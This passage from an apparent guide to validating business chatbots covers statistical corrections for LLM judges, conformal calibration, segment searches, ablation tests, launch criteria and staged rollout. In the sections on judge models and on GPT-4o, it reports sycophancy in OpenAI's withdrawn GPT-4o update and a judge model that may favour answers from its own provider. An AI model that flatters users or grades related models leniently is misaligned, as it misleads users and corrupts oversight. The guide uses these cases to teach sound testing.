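Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for judge models:

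true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 8% of the shop's answers. The true rate of bad answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 4%. Of every 1,000 answers, 40 are bad, and the grader catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good answers, so 48 of the 80 flags, or 60%, are false alarms.

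This grader's raw rate is too high when fewer than 20% of the answers are bad, and too low when more are. If the grader flagged only 4% of the answers, the formula would give −1.3%. A negative result usually means that the true rate is low and the estimate of specificity is slightly off.

Before copying a paper's formula, the validator should check which outcome the paper counts as positive. Lee and colleagues count a correct answer as positive, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the grader passes.

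### How much uncertainty the correction adds

If the grader scored 2,000 answers and flagged 8%, the ordinary 95% interval would run from about 6.8% to 9.2%. It would exclude the true rate of 4%, because it allows for chance in the choice of answers but not for the grader's mistakes. The corrected rate has a larger standard error:

standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/b + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/g] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

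Here f is the flagged rate among n machine-graded answers, r is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Se and Sp are estimated from answers that people have labelled, b of them bad and g good. Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples. In their simulations, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the flagged rate almost never did.

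Most of the uncertainty in the shop's example comes from specificity, because it applies to the 96% of answers that are good. If specificity is really 94% or 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate becomes 2.7% or 5.3%. The corrected rate changes less, to 4.6% or 3.5%, if sensitivity is really 70% or 90% instead of 80%, even though that is a much larger error.

Suppose people label 200 random answers and find about eight bad, and the grader scores a very large number of others. The corrected rate is then 4%, give or take 4.2 percentage points. The 200 hand labels alone would give a margin of 2.7 points, so using the grader makes the estimate less precise.

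When failures are rare, a grader has to be very accurate before its corrected failure rate beats an estimate from hand labels alone. At a 4% failure rate, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 97% on both, according to a formula from Lee and colleagues. They tested seven judge models on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough to beat human labels, though GPT-4.1 mini did so on an easier benchmark.

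Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, get more from the same labels with prediction-powered inference, in a version called PPI++. It starts from the failure rate that people found and adjusts it if the hand-labelled sample was unusual:

estimate = failure rate in the hand-labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the hand-labelled sample)

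The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow people's, and is about 0.39 here. Suppose people find that 4.5% of their sample is bad, and the grader flags 9% of that sample but 8% of everything else. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate is 4.5% + 0.39 × (8% − 9%) = 4.1%. Chen and colleagues' formulas give a margin of about 2.3 points in the shop's example, a modest improvement on 2.7.

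PPI++ is the better choice when the hand-labelled answers are a random sample from the same test. Lee and colleagues show that if the answers come from an earlier test with a different failure rate, prediction-powered estimates can be biased, but the older correction still works as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

### Testing against a strict pass mark

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the pass mark rather than the measured result. They calculate what share of answers the grader would flag if the chatbot were exactly at the limit, then require the measured share to be below that figure by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy.

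The grader flags 80% of false answers and 5% of good ones, so at the shop's 1% limit for false statements about refunds and warranties, it would flag 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.75% of answers. With 10,000 machine-graded answers and 200 hand labels, the margin is about 2.6 points, so the chatbot passes only if the grader flags less than about 3.2%. Even a flawless chatbot would almost certainly fail, because the grader would flag about 5% of its answers. People would have to label about 3,000 good answers for a flawless chatbot to have an even chance of passing. Alternatively, if people checked 299 answers and found no false statements, the chatbot would meet the same limit without a grader.

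Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 25%, where a good enough grader can beat hand labels alone. When the limit is strict, the grader is more useful for finding likely failures than for proving that failures are rare.

### Reusing error rates for another chatbot

Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to reuse the grader's old error rates for a new version of its chatbot. Suppose the new version, like the old one, makes false statements in 4% of its answers, but its plainer writing raises the grader's specificity from 95% to 97%. The grader now flags 6.1% of the answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimate of 1.4%, so the new version seems to make false statements in about a third as many answers as before.

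*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real judges. It measured their quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The correction divides by this number. A J of 1 means a perfect judge, and a J of 0 means one that flags good and bad answers equally often. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying the same error rates to both models here could make the corrected result favour the less accurate one with high confidence.

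In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, sharing the error rates gave worse comparisons than no correction. The validator should therefore hand-label answers from both versions and report J for each with its confidence interval. If the difference in J could be zero, sharing the error rates may be reasonable, but a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

### HCAT's two-stage calibration

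HCAT uses hand labels to interpret individual scores. Its first stage turns a score s, such as the similarity between an answer and its source, into the probability that a person would call the answer grounded. With yes-or-no labels, it uses logistic regression:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

The software fits a and b to the hand-labelled answers. If a = −12 and b = 15, a score of 0.80 means a 50% chance that a person would call the answer grounded, and a score of 0.95 means about 90%. For ratings with several levels, Sudjianto and colleagues suggest ordinal regression. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps, suits scores that don't follow a smooth curve.

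This stage can't fix a score that ranks answers in the wrong order. In the earlier embedding example, the false "21 days" scored 0.995 and the correct "fortnight" scored 0.95, so the false answer would also get the higher probability.

The second stage, conformal prediction, decides which verdicts to accept automatically. It needs a separate set of labelled answers:

1. For each answer, calculate 1 minus the probability that the first stage gave to the label the person chose. If a person called an answer grounded and the first stage gave that a probability of 0.9, the error score is 0.1.
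2. Sort the error scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and take the error score at the matching position as the cut-off.
4. For a new answer, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to remain. If the probability that an answer is grounded is above 0.7, only "grounded" remains, and below 0.3, only "not grounded" does. Between 0.3 and 0.7 both labels remain, so the answer goes to a person. If the cut-off is below 0.5, some answers keep neither label, and these also go to a person.

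### Checking the quantile formula

The position in step 3 is easiest to calculate as a rank, as in *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023):

rank = (n + 1) × confidence level, rounded up

With 99 labelled answers and 90% confidence, the cut-off is the 90th smallest error score. To express this as a quantile, Sudjianto and colleagues divide the rank by n + 1, whereas Angelopoulos and Bates divide it by n in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

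The two versions usually select the same score, including in this example, but software that interpolates between neighbouring scores can return a cut-off that is slightly too low with HCAT's version. They also differ when there are too few labels. With 50 labels and 99% confidence, the required rank is 51, but there are only 50 scores. The standard rule then accepts no automatic verdict and sends everything to a person. HCAT's version returns the largest of the 50 scores, which guarantees only 50/51, or about 98%. Dividing by n + 1 is correct if the list also contains an infinite score, as in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), but HCAT's list doesn't.

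### What the guarantee assumes

At 90% confidence, the remaining labels will, at least 90% of the time, include the one a person would choose. This holds even if the first stage is poor, although more answers then go to people. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the labelled and new answers behave as if they had been split at random from a single pool.

The 90% is an average over all answers, including those that keep both labels and therefore can't be wrong. If 300 of 1,000 answers go to a person because both labels remain, all 100 permitted errors could be among the 700 automatic verdicts, an error rate of 14%.

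Rare failures are a bigger problem. If 4% of the shop's answers are ungrounded, a grader that calls every answer grounded is right 96% of the time without catching a single failure. The remedy Angelopoulos and Bates describe is to calculate separate cut-offs from the good and the bad answers. The same approach works for groups of customers, since a grader could average 90% while getting every Spanish answer wrong. Each cut-off needs its own labelled answers, and bad ones are hard to collect.

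The guarantee also holds only on average across the possible sets of labelled answers. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 labels, in which case the real figure usually falls between 88% and 92%. With 100 labels, it could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

The guarantee fails if the labelled answers no longer represent the new ones. This could happen if the shop calibrates on autumn's questions and then gets many more Spanish ones in January. A new chatbot model or an update to the grader can also break the guarantee, much as retraining changed Perspective API's scores. If only the mix of questions has changed, the validator can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the labelled answers that resemble the new ones. Otherwise, people have to label a new sample.

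### The case for and against judge models

Sudjianto and colleagues object to using models as judges because they can share errors with the models they grade and because they are opaque. The exam-question test gives some evidence of shared errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash marked answers written by another Gemini model, and in at least 96.6% of its errors it passed a wrong answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour answers from its own provider's models. But they didn't test it on answers from other providers' models, so it may be lenient with all answers.

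Opacity is harder to fix. A judge can write out its reasons, but they may not be what produced the verdict.

The main reason to use a judge model is that it agrees better with people. The judge had the highest average agreement in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues. Unlike an embedding, a judge can also apply a shop's own written rule. Conformal prediction also works with judges. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes tests of nine conformal methods that use a judge's token probabilities to put an interval around its score. If the interval is wide, a person should probably check the answer.

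Checking the judge against hand labels also makes the objection about shared errors much weaker. If the judge and the chatbot both treat every laptop charger as 65 watts, a person who checks the specification will find the mistake, and the judge's measured sensitivity will fall. The shop can run a judge from a different provider and HCAT's similarity score on the same hand-labelled answers, and compare how many false refund terms each misses.

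## Finding the weak areas and deciding whether to launch

A chatbot can have a low overall failure rate and still fail badly on one kind of question. Suppose the invented shop's validator asks 400 questions in the same proportions as customers do, and people find a false statement in 12 of the answers, or 3%. Six of those 12 failures are among 20 warranty questions that take more than one step to answer, such as "My headphones broke in March and you sent me a new pair. How long is the warranty on those?" To answer that question, the chatbot has to combine the warranty page with the page on replacements. Its failure rate is 30% on these 20 questions and 1.6% on the other 380.

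If these questions make up 5% of the shop's 18,000 legitimate requests a month, customers will ask 900 of them and get about 270 false answers, but the shop's staff can correct only 60.

### Breaking results down by one feature, then by two

HCAT, the procedure for banks, looks for such weaknesses by breaking down scores in two ways. A marginal (one-way) analysis gives a separate score for each value of one feature, such as each topic. A bivariate (two-way) analysis gives a score for each combination of values from two features. Sudjianto and colleagues give the example of a model that handles simple questions on a topic well but struggles with "multi-hop" questions, whose answers draw on several pieces of information.

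The invented shop's 400 results look like this, with the number of false answers in each group:

| Topic | One-step questions | Multi-step questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 2 of 140 (1.4%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 3 of 180 (1.7%) |
| Deliveries | 1 of 70 (1.4%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Returns and refunds | 1 of 50 (2.0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 1 of 70 (1.4%) |
| Warranties | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 60 (11.7%) |
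| All topics | 5 of 300 (1.7%) | 7 of 100 (7.0%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |

The right-hand column and the bottom row are one-way breakdowns. The chatbot does well on one-step warranty questions and on multi-step questions about other topics, but builders who saw only these breakdowns might waste time rewriting every warranty page or trying to improve multi-step answers in general.

A one-way breakdown can also miss a weakness completely. Suppose a chatbot fails ten of 100 product questions in English and ten of 100 refund questions in Spanish, but none of 100 refund questions in English or 100 product questions in Spanish. The failure rate is 5% for each topic and 5% for each language, and only a two-way table of topic by language shows that all the failures are in two of the four combinations.

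Software testers look at pairs of features for a similar reason. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues, 2022) cites research on ordinary software in which testing every pair of settings typically detected 47% to 97% of the bugs. Some weaknesses depend on three or more features, but a test of 400 questions soon has too few cases in such narrow segments.

Sudjianto and colleagues also recommend charts. A heat map colours each cell of a two-way table by its score, so weak combinations stand out. Their one-way charts plot every answer as a separate dot, so one terrible answer stays visible even when the topic's average is good.

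### False alarms in a long search

Twenty questions are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, and six failures are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. But the weakness is almost certainly real. If the 12 failures had fallen at random among the 400 questions, the chance of six or more landing in those 20 would be about one in 180,000.

Smaller concentrations of failures are much less convincing. Suppose the chatbot is equally good at everything, and the validator divides the 400 questions into 20 segments of 20. With 12 failures scattered at random, about one test in three will contain a segment with three or more failures. A validator who saw only that segment would report a failure rate of at least 15% and ask the builders to fix a weakness that doesn't exist.

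Checking more segments produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison shows a difference about one time in 20 when none exists. Forty such comparisons produce about two false alarms on average, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. If each question has ten labels with four possible values each, there are 40 segments defined by one label and 720 defined by a pair of labels. The pairs alone could produce about 36 false alarms.

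The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a segment is flagged only if chance would produce that many failures less than 0.125% of the time. The multi-step warranty questions easily meet this standard. A segment with three failures in 20 does not, since chance would produce that many about 1.8% of the time. But the chatbot may really fail 15% of the time in that segment, and the correction would lead the validator to ignore the problem.

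It is usually better to write new questions for the suspect segment, using different passages where possible. The validator then makes only one comparison, chosen in advance, so the ordinary 5% significance level applies. Of 60 new questions, about two would fail if the segment's true failure rate matched the 3% average, and about nine would fail if it were 15%.

The validator should estimate the segment's failure rate from the fresh questions alone. The validator picked the segment because its first result was bad, and part of that was probably bad luck, so the rate tends to fall on a second test. If 15 of 60 new multi-step warranty questions fail, the new estimate is 25%, with a plausible range of about 16% to 37%.

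### Automatic searches for weak segments

Software can do the tedious work of checking hundreds of segments. Ackerman and colleagues describe FreaAI, an IBM tool for an earlier kind of chatbot that sorted each message into one of a fixed list of topics and then usually followed a script. FreaAI looks at properties of the messages, such as spelling mistakes and how hard it is to tell a message's topic from the others. It searches for values or ranges with unexpectedly many errors and reports only those that are very unlikely to be due to chance.

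FreaAI finds the boundaries of the ranges itself. Suppose the shop's chatbot does badly on questions of 35 to 60 words. A validator who divided the questions at 50 words would split the bad range between two groups and might not notice it in either.

The same kind of search works on a language-model chatbot if the validator records suitable features. These could include the number of passages an answer needs, the customer's language, the turn number in the conversation, and whether the question contains a date or the word "not". But the search can't find a weakness linked to a feature nobody recorded.

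To find missing features, the validator can give a language model 50 failed answers and 50 good ones and ask what distinguishes them. The model might suggest that many of the failures mention a replacement item. This is only a guess, because the pattern could be due to chance. The validator should therefore label fresh questions for the new feature and check whether the difference appears there too.

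When failures are concentrated in one area, someone should check the reference answers before blaming the chatbot. Ackerman and colleagues point out that in machine-generated test data, messages that are hard to classify are also more likely to be mislabeled. They suggest that people inspect those messages closely and only spot-check the easy ones. Multi-step warranty questions carry a similar risk, because the model that wrote them may have combined the two pages incorrectly.

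### Open-ended probing and the GPT-4o update

These searches cover only the questions in the test set and the failures the graders look for. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily (sycophancy). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains how the update got through the company's review. The offline evaluations, which OpenAI runs before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned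 about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on related problems, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The lack of a measure of flattery seems at least as important, because it left OpenAI weighing a few people's vague unease against a set of good scores. The A/B tests were also poorly suited to detecting flattery, since people often enjoy it. Approval ratings can favour a confident false answer over an honest refusal for much the same reason.

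A company can't hold back every release because one tester feels uneasy, but it can test whether the concern is justified. Suppose a colleague chats freely with the invented shop's new version for an hour and says it "agrees too easily". The validator asks for the conversations that gave that impression, then writes 100 questions in which a customer confidently states something false about a warranty. The old version accepts four of the false statements and the new one accepts 19. This confirms the colleague's impression and gives the shop a test it can repeat on every later version.

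OpenAI promised to let more users test and comment before deployment, and to widen its evaluations. For a small shop, useful testers would include someone from customer service, someone who knows nothing about electronics and a native speaker of each language the chatbot supports. They should test without a script, because a script would limit them to the problems its author had thought of.

### Removing one part at a time

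Once the validator has confirmed a weakness, the builders need to know which part of the chatbot causes it. They can make a test copy that customers can't reach, switch off or replace one part, and ask the same questions again. The 60 fresh warranty questions might give these results:

| Test copy | False answers, of 60 |
|---|---|
| Complete chatbot | 15 |
| Output filter switched off | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief removed | 14 |
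| Search bypassed and the right passages supplied | 5 |
| Right passages supplied and the instruction to be brief removed | 1 |

The output filter makes no difference. Most of the failures disappear when the model receives the right passages, so the main fault is in the search. It probably finds the warranty page but not the page on replacements.

Once the model has the right passages, removing the instruction to be brief cuts the false answers from five to one, perhaps because a short answer leaves out the condition that makes it true. While the search is broken, the instruction looks harmless because the chatbot gives a wrong answer with or without it. The builders should therefore repair the largest fault and then test the other parts again.

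A fall from five to one could also be luck, so each copy should answer the questions several times. The builders should compare the results question by question, as they would after an update.

The method also works for parts that aren't faulty in themselves. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. Running the same test with memory on and off would give an estimate of memory's effect.

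### Comparing the results with the pass marks

Suppose the builders repair the search and let the chatbot write longer answers about warranties. The validator then tests the new version on questions that the builders have never seen. The right-hand column gives the highest true failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

| Failure | Most the shop will accept | Result | Highest plausible rate |
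|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | None | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Slur, threat or sexual remark | None | 0 of 1,000 provocations | 0.3% |
| False statement about returns, refunds or warranties | 1% | 5 of 1,500 (0.3%) | 0.7% |
| False statement about a product | 3% | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 3.1% |
| Belittling reply | 0.5% | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) | 0.2% |
| Other breach under provocation | 5%, and no more than the base model's 4.1% | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 3.5% |
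| Refusal of a legitimate request | 5% | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 4.7% |

Every measured rate is within its limit, but the true rate for products could be slightly above 3%. Whether that counts as a pass depends on a rule that the shop should have set before the test. The chatbot passes if the rule concerns only the measured rate, but fails if the highest plausible rate must be below the limit. If it fails, the validator can ask for more test questions. The number of extra questions must also be fixed beforehand, because adding a few at a time and stopping at the first pass gives the chatbot many chances to pass by luck.

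Someone also has to read the failures. Suppose 20 of the 22 false statements about products concern cable colours or what comes in the box, while the other two recommend a charger with too high a voltage. The failure rate is well within the 3% limit, but those two answers could start a fire. They count as dangerous advice, and the shop accepts no failures of that kind, so the launch has to wait.

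If the shop changes a pass mark at this point, it should record the old mark, the new mark, the reason, who agreed to it, and whether they had already seen the results. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the shop had a good reason for the change or just wanted the chatbot to pass.

Keeping the chatbot off its weakest subject is sometimes a reasonable alternative to fixing it, but here it would leave staff with too much work. Sending them all the multi-step warranty questions would add 900 conversations a month. That would take up their entire capacity, and they need some of it for questions the chatbot refuses in other subjects.

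### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In 2024, reporters found that it told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both illegal, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

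The city's officials knew of the danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, on a chatbot that had misinformed an Air Canada passenger about refunds: "That can't happen to government." A partner at a company that worked on the tool said that they had dealt with concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down". That approach makes it hard for a validator to delay a launch when necessary, which is part of the job.

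It is hard to say what the city's own tests missed. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors received only a one-page summary of a 2023 test, with too little detail to show whether the test had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. But these failures were not obscure, since an employment lawyer asked to write 20 questions for such a chatbot would very likely have included one about tips and one about the minimum wage.

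After the first reports, the city improved some answers, appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. A warning doesn't lower the failure rate, and this one applied to much of the information the chatbot was meant to give business owners. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general questions about government services.

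Later in 2025, the auditors found faults using very simple tests. They asked about business waste, and the chatbot said it had no information. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. The response could also change if they wrote "nyc" instead of "NYC", or if they changed the word order of a question about summer camps for a five-year-old. A builder can remove some of these differences before the message reaches the model. Ackerman and colleagues suggest correcting spelling and converting text to lower case where capitals carry no meaning.

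The city replied that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate. According to the New York City Comptroller, the city had divided by the number of prompts recorded rather than the number of questions asked, which was larger. Dividing by questions asked gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025. The city had also left out answers that it classed as having "Room for Improvement". A company that sets its pass marks before testing therefore has to set the formula then too, including how it counts unanswered questions and borderline answers.

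The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the city put it at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many users were dissatisfied. The city's figure is only right if everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. The auditors' figure is based on the roughly 3% of answers that users rated, and those users may well have been the angriest. Reading a random sample of answers would have been more informative than either figure.

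The auditors recommended red teaming. The city disagreed, saying it already did red teaming and other testing. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money, after a member of his transition team saw the press reports. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

### Repairing and retesting

After the builders repair a fault, rerunning the questions that failed shows only whether the repair worked on those cases. To estimate the new version's failure rate, the validator needs a new set of held-back questions, and can use each set this way only once. After the builders have read the failures from a set, its questions become part of the ordinary test they run on every version.

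Repeated attempts, like repeated comparisons, raise the chance of a wrong conclusion. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 299 questions without a failure. If the builders submit ten versions with that failure rate, and each is tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The validator should record every attempt and ask for a larger test when a version passes after several failures.

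A fix can also create problems elsewhere. The shop's longer warranty answers give the chatbot more chances to make false claims, and the wider search may bring in irrelevant pages. The retest therefore has to cover every pass mark, with extra questions in the segment that the builders fixed.

### Releasing to a few customers first

Even a chatbot that passes every test should go to a small share of customers first, because real customers ask things that nobody put in the test. The shop could offer it to a random 5% of customers for two weeks and have people read every answer, about 500 in all. They would have about a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of answers at least once. That fault would reach about five customers, compared with about 100 in a full launch. For a fault that affects one answer in 1,000, the chance is only 39%, so a short trial can't replace targeted tests for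 rare dangers.

The shop should choose these customers at random, because volunteers tend to be more patient and better with technology, and staff already know how to phrase a question.

The shop should write down the conditions for stopping the trial before it begins. A single piece of dangerous advice or a single slur would end it. False statements about returns, refunds and warranties need a numerical threshold. About 167 of the 500 questions will concern these subjects. If the true failure rate were at the 1% limit, five or more false answers would occur only about 3% of the time, so five is a sensible threshold.

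As OpenAI's A/B tests showed, users can like a faulty version. The shop should use customers' ratings to choose which answers people review, and base the decision on what the reviewers find. It also needs a quick way to switch the chatbot off and send customers to staff.

If the trial goes well, the shop can raise the share to 25% and then to everyone.

### When to test again

A pass applies to one version of the chatbot, one set of documents and one mix of customers. The shop should agree in advance which changes call for another test:

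| What happens | What to test |
|---|---|
| The builders change the model, the instructions, the search or a filter | Every pass mark, with the old and new versions on the same day |
| The model's provider updates it without changing its name | The same, as soon as the shop notices |
| The shop changes a policy page | All questions that depend on the page, after updating the answer key |
| The chatbot takes on a new subject or language | New questions on it, before customers can ask any |
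| Someone reports a hard-gate failure | The chatbot stays off that subject until new questions around the failure all pass |
| Refusals or complaints leave their normal range | A random sample of recent answers |
| Three months pass without any of these | A shorter test with fresh questions |

The "normal range" needs a definition so that people can agree on whether a bad week signals a problem. Ackerman and colleagues recommend statistical control, which means raising an alarm only when a measure moves further than chance would explain. Suppose the shop checks 500 legitimate requests a week and the chatbot normally refuses 18 of them, or 3.6%. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.036 × 0.964) = 4.2. An alarm set two standard deviations above the average, at 27 refusals, would go off by chance once or twice a year. At three standard deviations, or 31 refusals, false alarms would be several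 years apart, but the shop would be slower to notice a modest deterioration.

Some changes come from customers. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 chatbot that received many questions about quarantine early in the pandemic, and later received questions about first vaccine doses, boosters and children. A test set from the first months would have been a poor measure of how well the chatbot handled the later questions.

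### What bank supervisors expect

The guidance that replaced the 2011 text, SR 11-7, in April 2026 describes three parts of validation and monitoring, as set out in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*:

- Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, its assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
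- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or data change.

The regulators expect the same principles to apply to models that a bank buys from a vendor, even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. They advise banks to consider further analysis before extending a model to a new use. New York made this kind of change when it extended its chatbot to general government services.

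The guidance isn't binding. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, the guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Because it excludes generative AI, each bank has to choose its own controls for a chatbot. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

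The OCC's November 2026 framework for its examiners gives an example in which a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts, because the program's failures could do more harm. By that reasoning, a chatbot that can issue refunds needs stricter testing than one that only explains them. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also suggests that banks reassess a system after any material change and monitor both its average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

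State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank that launches a chatbot should therefore expect examiners to ask how it tested the system, even though no federal rule prescribes the tests.
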